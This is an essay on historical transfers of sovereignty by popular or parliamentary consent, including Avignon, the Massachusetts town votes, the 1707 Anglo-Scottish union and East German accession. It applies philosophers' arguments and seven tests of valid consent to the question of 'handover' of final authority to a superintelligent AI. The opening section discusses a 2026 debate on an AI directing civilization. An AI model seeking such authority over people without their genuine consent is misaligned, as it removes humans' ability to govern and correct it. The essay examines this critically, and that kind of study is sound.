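# Historical transfers of sovereignty by popular consent as precedents for authorizing AI rule

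## What it means to transfer sovereignty by consent, and why AI raises the question

The closest historical precedent for people agreeing to be ruled by a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, is the transfer of sovereignty by consent. Peoples and their governments have sometimes agreed to give final authority over their affairs to another state, a union or a ruler, by popular vote, act of parliament or treaty. Whether anyone really consented is still disputed in many of these cases.

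The deliberate transfer of final decision-making power from humans to AI is called handover, and people in and around the AI industry debated it publicly in late 2026. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described a future that many AI developers in San Francisco regard as good, in which people live comfortably while an AI sets the direction of their civilization. Teslo found it hard to see how the plan included the consent of most of humanity. Later that month, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on a dispute among the heads of the leading AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, was still following the dispute on December 4.

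### Sovereignty and self-government

Sovereignty is final legal authority over a territory and its people, answerable to no higher government. Self-government is a people's power to choose and remove its rulers. A working democracy has both, but a people can lose its self-government while its state remains sovereign.

The Dutch came close to this after 1795. France overran the Netherlands and set up a client state there, the Batavian Republic, as it soon did in Switzerland and across Italy. Kolla writes in *Sovereignty, International Law, and the French Revolution* that these "Sister Republics" were autonomous in law, but that France more or less forced their people to draft constitutions on the French model and to agree to alliances that made them subservient. The Dutch therefore had their own constitution and treaties but little say over either. The republics kept the legal form of sovereignty,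 though one could argue that they were hardly sovereign, and Kolla calls them vassals in everything but name. A people that looked only at the legal form would have missed most of what it had lost.

The distinction matters for handover, which need not move a border or abolish a state. A country could stay sovereign in law while its people lost the power to remove whatever ruled them. The standard scholarly definition of a sovereignty referendum, given in *Contested Sovereignty* (Mendez and Germann 2018), a catalog of 602 votes held between 1776 and 2012, is a direct popular vote on reallocating sovereignty between at least two territorial centers. This definition excludes South Africa's 1992 vote on ending white-only rule, which changed who governed but did not move authority from one place to another. It would also exclude a vote on handover. The historical cases are therefore analogies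 to handover, some closer than others.

### How authority changes hands

Cession is a transfer of territory and authority by agreement, usually a treaty that a ruler or government signs. Denmark held a referendum at home in 1916 on ceding its Caribbean islands to the United States. Accession means joining an existing state or union on its terms, as Hawaii and Alaska did when they became American states in the late 1950s. In an annexation, a state absorbs territory, often by force and sometimes with a vote afterwards, as revolutionary France did in Savoy and Nice. A merger replaces two or more states with a new one. Egypt and Syria each voted on such a plan in 1958.

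Pooled sovereignty is a looser arrangement in which states exercise some of their authority jointly, through common institutions where each has a say. The European Union, for instance, has final authority over trade but not defense, and its members remain internationally recognized states. Pooling only makes sense if sovereignty can be divided, as Mendez and Germann assume. They treat sovereignty as a right to make authoritative political decisions, which one body may hold over some matters and another over the rest.

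These labels don't show whether the people being transferred were willing. A king can cede a province without telling its inhabitants beforehand, and a people can ask to be annexed. The labels also don't show how much self-government the people have afterwards. Hawaiians who voted for statehood gained voting members of Congress and a vote for president, so they gave up very little self-government and arguably gained some.

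The direction of the vote matters more. Mendez and Germann distinguish "integrative" votes, in which loyalties and authority move toward a new common center, from "disintegrative" ones, in which a territory pulls away from its existing center. Independence votes belong to the second group, which has grown fast since 1945. They are weak evidence about giving authority away, because voters who choose independence bring decisions closer to themselves. If they come to regret it, they will usually still have a government they can remove, though many new states have soon become dictatorships. Voters who give authority away reduce their own power to make later decisions. Those who come to regret the choice, including everyone too young to have voted, may have no way to act on it.

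Independence votes can teach us about procedure, such as who may vote, how to word the question, and what to do about the losing side. But no number of honest independence votes would show that a people had ever freely agreed to stop governing itself. Evidence of that has to come from integrative votes, and peoples sometimes refuse in those. Rhode Island, the only state to put the United States Constitution to a popular vote, rejected it in 1788 and later joined by a route that avoided a referendum.

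### The idea of asking first

Kolla writes that before 1789, European territory passed by marriage, succession or conquest, and the wishes of the inhabitants hardly counted. The idea that their wishes should count has origins in both America and France.

The American precedent is a set of town meetings in Massachusetts. Edmonds (1925), in *How Massachusetts Received the Declaration of Independence*, prints the journal of the colony's House of Representatives, which records that on May 9, 1776 the House recommended that every town tell its representatives what it thought about independence from Britain. The House asked the Council to agree, but the Council refused. According to a letter written that week, some councillors feared that the question would embarrass the Continental Congress and turn other colonies against Massachusetts. Their opponents answered that constituents ought to instruct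 their delegates without waiting to be asked. On May 10, a few hours before the session ended, the House bypassed the Council by issuing the question as its own opinion. It asked whether the inhabitants would "solemnly engage with their Lives and Fortunes" to support independence if Congress declared it for the colonies' safety.

The House relied on newspapers to circulate the question, but some towns did not see them in time. On June 7 it ordered 150 handbills for the towns that had not replied. Most of the surviving answers are emphatic. Leverett voted Yes unanimously on June 18, according to its return in the Quill Project's records. Greenwich did so on July 1, "not one dissenting", the day before Congress voted to separate. But Utah Valley University's *Select Town Declarations in Massachusetts, May—July 1776* also includes Barnstable, which voted the question down on June 25.

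Barnstable's No is better evidence of consent than several of the unanimous returns, because it shows that a town could refuse. Elsewhere, neighbors voted in open meeting, in wartime, on whether to pledge their lives to a cause, so a doubter had good reason to stay at home. The question was also conditional, in that the towns promised to back a decision by Congress rather than making it themselves.

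Mendez and Germann nevertheless call this the first sovereignty referendum of the modern era. They define a referendum as "any popular vote on an issue of policy" that a state or at least a state-like authority organizes. The vote may be binding or advisory, lawful or unlawful, and may be held by ballot or by a show of hands in a town hall. They do not count votes to choose delegates who will then decide, so they exclude the Ionian Islands' 1863 vote on union with Greece, which other lists include.

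The French beginning is more relevant because it concerned giving territory to a state. On May 22, 1790, the National Assembly in Paris adopted a decree on the right to make war and peace. Its fourth article made any minister who started a war of aggression liable to prosecution for a crime against the nation, because France renounced all wars of conquest and would never use its forces against the liberty of any people (printed in the parliamentary record just before Martineau, Goupil de Préfeln et al., *Discussion sur un article additionnel au décret sur le droit de paix*). Hunt notes that a second declaration followed in August 1791. Having renounced conquest, France needed some other title to any land it acquired.

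Kolla calls France's annexation of Avignon the first time that territory changed hands on the legal basis of its people's will. The city lay inside France but had belonged to the popes since the Middle Ages. In the spring of 1790 its inhabitants tried to copy the municipal reforms under way around them, but the Pope rejected their demands. In a series of plebiscites, or popular votes, they declared themselves "free, sovereign, and independent" and asked France to annex them. The French Assembly hesitated for more than a year, amid long legal debate and some bloodshed, before decreeing the union in September 1791.

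Accounts differ on how far the people of Avignon drove its annexation by France. Kolla writes that the impetus came mostly from locals and that Paris was reluctant. Mendez and Germann write that France staged the 1791 vote in Avignon and the neighboring papal territory of the Comtat Venaissin, and they treat both as conquered land. The two accounts may partly describe different votes, since Kolla cites the records of the city's own district meetings in June 1790. Even so, a request from the local population differs greatly from a vote arranged by the annexing power, and Avignon has served as a precedent for both.

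The second kind soon prevailed. After war broke out in 1792, French armies consulted the inhabitants of Belgium using the procedures developed in Avignon, and changed those procedures when they disliked the answer. Some argued that France could annex a people who lacked the "courage to want to be free". The French went further in the Rhineland, where one official asked whether France had consulted the will of the people and replied, "The will of peoples, it is their interests." Within about three years of annexing Avignon, France had gone from requiring a people's consent to working out for itself what they would consent to. Kolla, in *The French Revolutionary Origins of National Self-Determination*, describes the people's will in these later land-grabs as a "legal fig-leaf".

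### Seven tests

Holding a vote is clearly not enough. Seven conditions separate consent that could justify a transfer of sovereignty from consent that only makes one look legitimate. An invented example can show what each condition adds. The people of Ostrey, an island republic, are deciding whether to join a larger neighbor. The example starts with a decision that nobody could fault, then changes it to fail one condition at a time.

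1. A body entitled to speak for the people. Those who decide must be the people concerned, or representatives with authority over this question. Ostrey fails if its harbor board, which islanders elect to set mooring fees, debates the union for a year and then freely approves it on everyone's behalf.
2. Freedom from force. Nobody should vote under violence or the threat of it. Ostrey fails if the neighbor's gunboats lie off the capital until the polls close, even if the neighbor would in fact have respected a No.
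3. Real alternatives. The choice must include the serious options that are actually available. Ostrey fails if the ballot offers full union or no change, and omits the loose association that most islanders want and the neighbor is willing to grant.
4. Adequate information. People must be able to find out what they are agreeing to. Ostrey fails if the treaty runs to 900 pages and nobody has translated it into the language that the islanders read.
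5. An honest procedure. Eligible people must be able to vote, and officials must count what they cast. Ostrey fails if clerks in two districts add blank papers to the Yes pile and so reverse a narrow defeat.
6. The power to refuse. A No must stop the transfer. Ostrey fails if its government peacefully completed the union in the spring, holds a free vote on it in the autumn, and has already provided that the union will stand whatever the result.
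7. A way back. The people must keep some workable means of undoing the choice. Ostrey fails if the treaty makes the union perpetual and forbids any later vote on leaving.

The last condition is the most contestable. Many respectable federations don't allow their members to leave, and one might argue that if a people can bind itself at all, it can bind itself permanently. Failing only this condition is a much less serious defect than holding the vote under military threat.

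A transfer can pass each of the seven tests to a greater or lesser degree. A gunboat offshore is less of a threat than a soldier beside the ballot box, and a treaty that few people read is still better than a secret one. The Massachusetts towns do fairly well on information because the question was short and public, except where newspapers did not reach. They do well on entitlement by the standards of 1776 but badly by later standards, because women could not vote.

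Strength in one respect does not always make up for weakness in another. If a vote could not have stopped the transfer, counting it carefully does not change that. Organizers sometimes require more than a bare majority. Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum, for example, required turnout above 50 percent and a Yes share of 55 percent.

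## Whether a people can validly give up self-government

The seven tests assume that a people can validly give up self-government if it does so in the right way. Some philosophers deny this, comparing it to a contract to become a slave, which would not be binding even if the person who signed it was free, sober and well informed. If they are right, a vote to give up self-government is void even if the vote is fair.

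### The argument that it can

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius made the same comparison and drew the opposite conclusion. In his 1625 treatise on the law of war and peace, he argued against writers who held that supreme power always stays with the people, who may therefore punish a bad king. Hebrew and Roman law both let a man make himself another's slave, and Grotius saw no reason why a people could not likewise hand over the whole right of governing itself. To the objection that we should not presume any people meant to do this, he answered that he was asking what a people may lawfully do. He also held that the dangers of such a transfer did not make it unlawful, since every form of government has dangers.

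He thought that a people facing ruin or extreme want could have good reason to submit. One of his examples is Capua, the chief city of Campania in southern Italy, which in 343 BC surrendered its people, land and temples to Rome in return for protection from the Samnites. Rome had not caused the danger, so it did not force the agreement, but Capua could hardly refuse. The city went over to Hannibal in 216 BC, and Rome later retook it and abolished what remained of its self-government.

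For the argument to work, liberty has to be something a person can sell, like a house. A people also has to own its liberty as a single owner, so that it can sell on behalf of those who object and those not yet born. And the sale has to be final. Even Jean Barbeyrac, who translated and annotated Grotius, disagreed with this last premise, because he thought a people always tacitly keeps the right to take power back from a ruler who flagrantly abuses it.

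The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes avoided the second premise by starting from individuals. Chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated", distinguishes an author, who owns an action, from an actor, who performs it on the author's behalf. An actor who makes an agreement within his authority binds the author as if the author had made it himself. Hobbes uses this distinction in chapter 17, where each individual agrees with every other to give up the right of governing himself to one man or assembly, and to authorize all its actions, provided that the others do the same. The ruler is not a party to any of these agreements.

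Hobbes sets out the harsh consequences in chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*. The ruler promised nothing, so he cannot forfeit his power by breaking a promise. His subjects have authorized everything he does, so they cannot accuse him of injuring them, and they cannot replace him without his permission. Anyone who voted against him must accept the majority's choice or stay in the state of war, where others may justly kill him.

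Hobbes's argument depends on the claims that life without a common power is a war of everyone against everyone, and that only unlimited power can end it. The second claim is weaker. In chapter 16, he himself allows people who authorize a representative to limit the commission, and they are then responsible only for what they authorized. He argues that a people could not limit its ruler in this way because nobody could judge whether the ruler had broken the terms, so the parties would go back to fighting. But constitutional states have courts and elections that settle many such disputes without a war.

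Hobbes also needs agreements made out of fear to be binding. In chapter 20 he argues that people who submit to a conqueror fear the conqueror, while people who set up a ruler fear one another. If fear voided agreements, he concludes, nobody would owe obedience anywhere. This argument treats a danger the ruler relieves like a danger the ruler creates. Capua turned to Rome because it feared the Samnites, whereas a city that surrenders to a besieging army fears the army itself. If that city's promise is binding, armies have one more reason to besiege cities.

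Even *Leviathan* limits the transfer. No agreement can remove a person's right to defend their own body, and subjects owe obedience only for as long as the ruler can protect them. Hobbes also argues that people who already have a sovereign cannot agree to obey a new one unless the present one allows it, so his theory is hard to use in defense of a people voting to join another state.

### The argument that it cannot

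In *The Social Contract* (1762), the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered Grotius by name, asking what a people gets in return for giving itself away. He argued that the bargain is always a bad one, because subjects feed their king rather than being fed by him, and if he offers them peace, prisoners in a dungeon have that too. Only a mad people would give itself away for nothing, he added, and "madness creates no right". This is the weakest part of his case, because a people can get something real in exchange, as Capua got an army.

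Rousseau's argument about children is better. Parents may set terms for a child's welfare, but they cannot give the child away irrevocably. To be legitimate, an absolute government would therefore need each new generation to accept it, and a government that each generation could reject would no longer be absolute. Rousseau raises a similar problem about dissenters. Before a people can give itself to a king by majority vote, its members must already have agreed to accept majority decisions. Without that agreement, he argues, a hundred people who want a master have no right to vote on behalf of ten who do not.

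Rousseau's main argument rests on his definition of sovereignty as the exercise of the general will, the citizens' common will for the common good. He holds that a people can lend its power to officials and can limit, modify or take back that power whenever it likes. But it cannot decide today to want whatever a ruler will want tomorrow. A people that "promises simply to obey" dissolves itself by that act, because a master and his subjects are not a body that can will anything in common.

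Every promise binds a future will, but someone who promises to repay a loan knows what they will owe, unlike someone who promises to obey any command. The argument is therefore stronger against unconditional obedience than against a treaty with definite terms. Rousseau nevertheless goes further and says that a sovereign people can never submit to another sovereign or alienate any part of itself. Read literally, this would stop a small republic from joining a federation of equals. His own founding contract points to a milder conclusion. In it, each person gives up everything to the whole community and gains the same rights over the others that they gain over him. Two peoples that merged on equal terms would be doing much the same thing.

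The English philosopher John Locke had already reached a similar limit in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that nobody can give away more power than they have, and that because people have no right to destroy their own lives, they cannot give a ruler absolute power over them. His reading of Hebrew law also undercuts Grotius's example. Locke noted that a man who sold himself had sold only his labor. His master had to release him after a set time, or at once if the master destroyed the man's eye or knocked out a tooth.

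Locke thought that human lives belong to God, a premise that a reader who believes adults may end their own lives has little reason to accept. Even if accepted, the premise rules out only absolute power. Locke thought people could join an existing government, and that whoever does so authorizes its legislature to make laws for the public good. But he objected to rulers making that choice for them. In the chapter *Of the Dissolution of Government*, he argues that a prince or legislature that delivers its people to a foreign power dissolves the government, because the people formed a society to live under its own laws. Germany's Constitutional Court has similarly held that only the German people, not their parliament, could merge the country into a European federal state.

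### Keeping a vote

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made a version of the argument that does not depend on God or a general will. He held that we should respect people's choices because we value their liberty. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act, and Mill wrote that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free." Valuing liberty is therefore no reason to enforce the contract.

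Suppose Ostrey, the invented island republic, has 100,000 voters and joins a democracy on equal terms, making an electorate of 10 million. The islanders have 1 percent of the votes, and the mainland can outvote them on everything, including their own fishing. But they can still campaign, find allies and help remove a government. They will use their freedom again at the next election, so Mill's argument does not apply. Mill approved of some mergers of this kind. He thought Bretons and Basques had gained by becoming French citizens with full rights.

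Suppose instead that Ostrey accepts a governor whom the mainland appoints, and that the islanders get no vote in mainland elections and no date for reviewing the arrangement. They have used their political freedom to give it up. This is much closer to Mill's case, though unlike slaves, Ostrey's people can still marry, trade and emigrate. Mill also accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to consent to some limits on their freedom.

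In another respect, the comparison with slavery understates the case against Ostrey. A man who sells himself gives away only his own freedom, whereas those who vote Yes also give away the freedom of their opponents and of their children. Mill let people do as they liked only where they did not harm others, so he would have had a second objection.

The philosophers who say a people cannot give up self-government therefore have a strong case against a permanent promise to obey, but a weak one against joining a larger self-governing body. Real transfers can fall between the two. A one-party state may give its new citizens a vote that cannot remove anyone from office, and a small people in a democracy may lose every vote it cares about.

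### Whether anyone ever consented

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that this debate had little to do with how governments begin. In his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract", he argued that almost all of them started in conquest or usurpation, and that people obey them out of habit. He called consent the best foundation for government, but said that it had very seldom existed. Even in England's revolution of 1688, which its admirers treated as a model of consent, a majority of about 700 people made the decision for nearly 10 million.

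Hume rejected the defence of contract theory that people consent tacitly by staying in a country. He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who does not consent to the captain's authority by failing to jump into the sea. By this reasoning, a population that stays after an annexation has not thereby accepted it. Locke had similarly complained that many writers had "mistaken the force of arms for the consent of the people".

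Hume thought people should obey a government, whether or not they had agreed to it, because society could not survive otherwise. That makes consent largely unnecessary, which is convenient for an annexing power. The French official in the Rhineland who equated the will of peoples with their interests could have used a version of this argument.

The American philosopher A. John Simmons accepts most of Hume's facts but keeps the requirement of consent. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he argues that real consent does bind people, that few have given it, and that most of us therefore have no general duty to obey our governments. Silence can sometimes count as consent. If the chairman of a board announces a new meeting time and asks for objections, the members who say nothing have agreed, because they know what he is asking and could object easily and without serious consequences.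 Staying in the country where one was born does not meet these conditions.

A fair referendum comes much closer, since the voters know they are being asked. But if consent has to be personal, a referendum binds at most those who voted Yes, unless the others had agreed beforehand to accept the result. The seven tests are less strict, because under them a majority can decide for a people. Rousseau thought this required an earlier unanimous agreement.

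### What international law requires

The law has mostly regulated the procedure for giving up self-government and left open the philosophical question of whether a people can validly do so. Its fullest statement on giving up separate statehood is Resolution 1541, which the UN General Assembly adopted on December 15, 1960. The resolution was meant only to settle when a colonial power could stop reporting to the UN on a territory. The power could stop once the territory became independent, entered a free association with an independent state, or integrated with one. Such Assembly resolutions are not binding in themselves, but the International Court of Justice relied on this one in its 1975 opinion on Western Sahara.

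Principle IX sets the conditions for integration. The territory should already have advanced self-government and free political institutions, so that its people can choose responsibly. They should then choose freely and with full knowledge of the change in their status, through an impartial process based on universal adult suffrage.

The main rules on coerced treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which rejects Hobbes's view that agreements made out of fear are binding. Article 51 denies legal effect to consent obtained by threatening a state's representative. Article 52 voids a treaty procured by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. Both would apply today to a case like that of Emil Hácha, the Czechoslovak president, in Berlin in March 1939. German leaders bullied him and threatened to bomb Prague until he signed away his country's independence.

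| Test | Principle IX of Resolution 1541 | Articles 51 and 52 of the Vienna Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled body | Yes: the territory's people, by universal adult suffrage | No: the state's consent is enough |
| Freedom from force | In general terms: the people must express their wishes freely | Yes, for personal threats and unlawful force |
| Real alternatives | No | No |
| Adequate information | Yes: full knowledge of the change in status | No, though a separate article deals with fraud |
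| Honest procedure | Yes, with UN supervision optional | No |
| Power to refuse | By implication: integration must result from the people's wishes | Only in that a state must be free of such threats when it agrees |
| A way back | No | No |

Neither set of rules ensures that a people has a real alternative to consenting. Resolution 1541 recognizes three possible outcomes for a colony, but Principle IX does not require the ballot to offer more than one of them. Article 52 does not cover economic pressure. A group of mostly African, Asian and Latin American states wanted to include it, but the conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning it.

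The resolution lets the people of a territory that chooses free association change its status later. It has no such provision for integration, even though integration is the more complete transfer. The difference makes some sense because Principle VIII requires an integrated people to have equal citizenship and equal representation at every level of government, so they at least keep a vote, as in the first version of Ostrey.

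Neither text protects the people of an independent country. Resolution 1541 applies to colonies, and the two articles apply only where there is coercion. An uncoerced government could therefore sign its country over to another state without consulting its people and violate neither text.

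## Consent given by parliaments: Scotland in 1707 and East Germany in 1990

An elected parliament has a better claim than a monarch or a cabinet to give up its country's sovereignty, because the people chose it, though they may not have chosen it for that purpose. Most government relies on representative consent, which elected members give on the people's behalf. People generally accept a tax as valid, for example, even if voters never approved it themselves.

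A vote to abolish the state differs from ordinary legislation because it removes voters' usual remedy. If members raise taxes after promising not to, voters can throw them out, and the next parliament can repeal the tax. Members who abolish their own parliament never face its voters again, and the body that replaces it answers mostly to other people. They therefore need authority for the decision before they make it. Locke doubted that they could have it, since a people gives its legislature power only "to make laws, and not to make legislators". A more lenient view is that members can speak for their people on abolition if voters knew it was at issue when they elected them.

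East Germany's parliament voted to end its own state five months after an election fought largely over unification. Scotland's parliament did the same without a comparable election. Both arguably had a better claim to speak for their people than chiefs who signed treaties of cession. They also went further than Newfoundland's legislature, which only suspended itself in 1933.

### How Scotland came to vote

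Scotland and England had shared a monarch since 1603 but kept separate parliaments. In 1700 the last surviving child of the future Queen Anne died, and the next year the English Parliament settled the crown on her Protestant relatives in Hanover. Scotland's parliament declined to follow, which began five years of acrimony, according to 1723 Constitutions' *‘The King Over the Water’*. Its Act of Security, which became law in 1704, kept open the possibility of a separate Scottish monarch. England was at war with France, which was sheltering the exiled Catholic Stuarts, and did not want a Stuart on the Scottish throne.

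The English Parliament replied with the Alien Act of 1705. Unless Scotland settled the succession or opened talks on a union by Christmas, Scots would become foreigners in English law and could no longer sell cattle, linen or coal in England. The Scots agreed to talk, and England repealed those penalties before they took effect.

Scotland was in a weak position to defy England's threats. Between 1698 and 1700, a Scottish company had tried to found a trading colony at Darien, on the isthmus of Panama. Disease and Spanish forces defeated the colony, about 2,000 people died, and investors lost a substantial part of the country's capital. Many Scots blamed their king, William, who was also king of England and had ordered the English colonies not to help.

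The Scottish parliament let Queen Anne choose Scotland's negotiators as well as England's. In London in the spring of 1706, the Scots suggested a looser arrangement, but the English would discuss only an "incorporating" union, meaning one kingdom with one parliament. The Scots gave way within days. The resulting 25 articles opened English and colonial markets to Scottish traders. They also promised Scotland about £398,000, known as the Equivalent, partly as compensation for taking on a share of England's debt. More than half of it was for the Darien investors, some of whom sat in the parliament that would vote on the treaty.

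### Bribery or conviction

Robert Burns later wrote that the Scots were "bought and sold for English gold". Whatley (2014), in *An expert guide to the Union of 1707*, re-examines this claim and the allegation that English ministers had an invasion force ready in case the Scottish parliament rejected the union.

In 1706 the English Treasury secretly sent £20,000 to Scotland, where ministers distributed it to politicians, supposedly as overdue salary. More than £12,000 went to the Duke of Queensberry, who was managing the parliament for the queen and already supported the union. The Duke of Atholl took £1,000 and still opposed it. Some of the salary was owed, but paying it in secret shortly before the recipients voted was still a way of influencing the vote. *The Treaty of Union* (Bowie, 2012) counts patronage and the payment of arrears among the methods that secured ratification, along with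 pamphlets, crowd control and secret agents, one of whom was the novelist Daniel Defoe.

The argument that supporters of union acted from conviction starts with their past experience. Whatley writes in *The Scots and the Union of 1707* that, until recently, most historians had overlooked unionist politicians who had suffered under the later Stuart kings. These politicians had reason to fear a Stuart restoration long before anyone offered them money. The summary of his 2014 book, *The Scots and the Union*, lists French aggression and the defense of Protestantism among the motives for union, and attributes elite opposition mainly to party and dynastic advantage. Trade mattered too. Only 19 members voted against the article that opened English and colonial markets.

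Scott, in *Scottish Affairs*, rejects the idea that England and Scotland reached a reasonable agreement through free and fair negotiation. He thinks the idea survives because the English do not want to believe they were bullies and the Scots do not want to believe they surrendered to bribery and intimidation.

Szechi takes a position between these two, which fits the evidence better than either. London could not easily force a union on the Scottish Parliament, but it could help its Scottish allies bring one about. The threat to trade brought Scotland into negotiations, and money probably helped keep the majority together. But many members who voted Yes had reasons that did not depend on the £20,000.

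Even if members of the Scottish Parliament voted for union out of conviction, it remains open whether the Scottish people consented. Voting sincerely is better than selling a vote, but it does not give members the authority to abolish the state.

### What the petitions show

Scotland had last held a general election in 1702, before an incorporating union was the issue. Few people could vote, and the nobles, who sat in the same chamber as the elected members, had inherited their seats. Bowie (2018), in *National Opinion and the Press in Scotland before the Union of 1707*, points out that a meaningful number of Scots nevertheless took part in the public debate.

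Opponents of the union used petitions to show what the country thought, while hardly anyone petitioned in favor. In the interview *Karin Bowie on political petitioning and participative subscription* (2024), Bowie says she found more than 20,000 signatures. The signers ranged from magistrates and landowners to craftsmen and farm tenants. Church elders and notaries wrote down the names of those who could not write. The signers made up about 2 percent of Scotland's roughly one million people and perhaps 8 percent of its adult men.

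Scottish Archives for Schools concludes that political elites orchestrated the campaign against union but that people signed the petitions willingly. It draws on *Addresses against Incorporating Union, 1706-1707*, in which Bowie published the texts of all 80 petitions, and also quotes Sir John Clerk of Penicuik, who wrote that "not even one per cent approved" of what parliament was doing. Clerk could not have measured this, but he had helped negotiate the treaty and supported it, so he had little reason to exaggerate the opposition.

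Whatley describes opinion as sharply divided, with a large body of "don't knows". He thinks many more Scots grudgingly accepted the union than wanted it. Petitions cannot settle his disagreement with Clerk, because they record only people whom organizers reached and who felt strongly enough to sign. They are good evidence that opposition was broad, but only weak evidence of its size. Even on Whatley's account, most Scots would have preferred a federal union, which parliament was not voting on.

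Some opponents went beyond petitions. In October 1706 an Edinburgh crowd attacked the house of Sir Patrick Johnston, one of the negotiators. Rioting broke out in Glasgow after the provost refused to support a petition, and in Dumfries protesters burned the articles in public. Scottish ministers feared an uprising, and English troops moved closer to the border.

Clerk wrote that reading out the petitions was a formality, because members had already made up their minds. He was right about the main question, but Bowie concludes that the campaign strongly affected the terms of the union. The Church of Scotland, or Kirk, got the most important concession, a separate act guaranteeing its Presbyterian government, in which ministers and elders rule through elected assemblies. Its leaders had feared absorption into a state with an Anglican established church, run by bishops. According to Christian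 Heritage Edinburgh's *The Union of 1707* (2024), the minister William Carstares steered them toward acceptance by warning that the alternative was probably another Catholic king. The treaty also kept Scotland's courts and allowed changes to private law only for the "evident utility" of people in Scotland.

On January 16, 1707, the Scottish parliament ratified the Treaty of Union by about 110 votes to 67. It had listened to public opinion on the terms, but no electorate had ever instructed it to accept a union.

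### East Germany's mandate

For most of its history, East Germany's parliament, the Volkskammer, had approved whatever the ruling party wanted. After the Berlin Wall opened in November 1989, the country held its first free parliamentary election on March 18, 1990. Turnout was about 93 percent, and the campaign was largely about unification with West Germany. The Alliance for Germany, three conservative parties that promised unity as fast as possible, won 48 percent of the vote. The Social Democrats, who also wanted unity but were more cautious about the pace, won 22 percent. Bündnis 90, formed by civil rights activists who had led the protests against the old regime, won less than 3 percent. The Volkskammer's *Stenografische Niederschrift* (1990), its verbatim minutes, records that the new members unanimously declared the election valid on April 5.

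East Germans still had to decide how to unite with West Germany, whose constitution, the Basic Law, offered two routes. Article 23 allowed other parts of Germany to join, after which the Basic Law would apply there. Article 146 provided for the Basic Law to lapse once the German people had freely adopted a new constitution. If East Germans took this second route, they would help found a state instead of joining an existing one.

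Activists had hoped to enter the negotiations with a democratic constitution of their own. The Round Table, where opposition groups and the old parties had negotiated over the winter, produced a draft on April 4. The German monthly Blätter's *Verfassung der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik* (1990) prints it in full. Article 132 allowed accession to West Germany only through an agreement approved by two thirds of the Volkskammer's members and then by a referendum. The agreement was also supposed to work toward an all-German assembly to write a constitution.

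The Volkskammer debated the draft on April 19. Prime Minister Lothar de Maizière, a Christian Democrat, had just told it that the voters' mandate required unity as quickly as possible but on good terms, and that Article 23 was the best way to get both. Brigitta Kögler of the Alliance argued that a new constitution would soon be obsolete and would require two-thirds majorities where a simple majority would do. She added that the people had already repealed the old constitution by voting on March 18. Someone shouted that she had been elected under it. Jürgen Schwarz of the German Social Union (DSU), another Alliance party, said a proper constitutional debate would take months that the country did not have. He said East Germany needed unity "to survive, to avoid chaos", according to the Volkskammer minutes. He reminded Bündnis 90 that people, especially the young, had fled the old system in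 large numbers, and warned that more would leave if politicians like them were in charge.

Gerd Poppe, speaking for Bündnis 90 and the Greens, said that a majority seemed to want a single state, and members on the government benches laughed at the word "seemed". He added that this was still unproven, because no referendum had been held on the form unity should take. He cited a West German poll in which 42 percent of East Germans wanted a new East German constitution, 38 percent wanted a new German one, and only 9 percent wanted to adopt the Basic Law as it stood. He said that joining first and discussing the constitution afterwards would be like an act of submission.

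The poll weakens de Maizière's claim by suggesting that East Germans who voted for fast unification had not thereby chosen the Basic Law. But this evidence is limited, because someone can want a new constitution without being willing to wait a year for it, and Poppe did not mention any question about delay. The mandate for unity was overwhelming, but the one for Article 23 came from just under half the voters, plus a coalition agreement that the Social Democrats signed after the election. Later in April the Volkskammer voted 179 to 167 against even sending the Round Table's draft to a committee.

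### The vote to accede

East Germany nearly ended much earlier than it did, when the DSU proposed on June 17 that it join West Germany that same day, with no treaty in place. The research service of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, writes that a majority was forming for the motion and that de Maizière and the Social Democrats' leader barely stopped it. Two weeks later East Germany adopted the West German mark. Its economy worsened rapidly over the summer, despite billions in western aid.

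De Maizière called a special sitting on the evening of August 22 to settle the date. A motion for immediate accession failed around one in the morning, with 56 votes in favor, 183 against and 125 abstentions, according to Eisel. Before dawn the members approved accession from October 3 by 294 votes to 62, with 7 abstentions. Gregor Gysi, who led the successor to the old ruling party, said with regret that parliament had just voted for the end of the German Democratic Republic, and most of the other members cheered.

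The members did not yet have a finished treaty. The official text in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschluß der Volkskammer der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik vom 23. August 1990* (1990) says they assumed the negotiations would be complete by the date they had set. Fixing the date before agreeing the terms is a poor way to bargain, although most of the work was done by late August. The two governments signed the treaty on August 31. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Abstimmung zum Einigungsvertrag in der Volkskammer*, the Volkskammer approved it on September 20 by 299 votes to 80, and the Bundestag approved it the same day by 440 to 47.

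The Round Table's draft would have required 267 votes in the Volkskammer, and both decisions easily exceeded that number. East Germany skipped only the referendum that the draft also required.

### Was a founding vote lost?

Those who wanted to unify quickly had good reasons. Many people had already left East Germany, its economy was failing, and unification needed the agreement of the Soviet Union, where hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev a year later. Accession also made informed consent easier, because the Basic Law had been in force for four decades and East Germans could see on western television what life under it was like, whereas nobody knew what constitution an all-German assembly would write.

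These are strong arguments against spending a year on a new constitution, but weaker against a referendum on the finished treaty. Germans voted in a national election on December 2, 1990, and East Germans could have voted on the treaty that day if accession had waited two months. They would almost certainly have approved it. Supporters of speed could say this made a referendum pointless, but it also meant that holding one carried little risk, and the vote would have given eastern Germans a decision of their own to look back on.

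The unification treaty, printed in Blätter, rewrote the preamble to the Basic Law. The new preamble declared that the German people had given itself this constitution, and that Germans in all the states, which it listed by name, had completed their unity "in free self-determination". Neither East nor West Germans had ever voted on the Basic Law, which state parliaments in the West had ratified in 1949.

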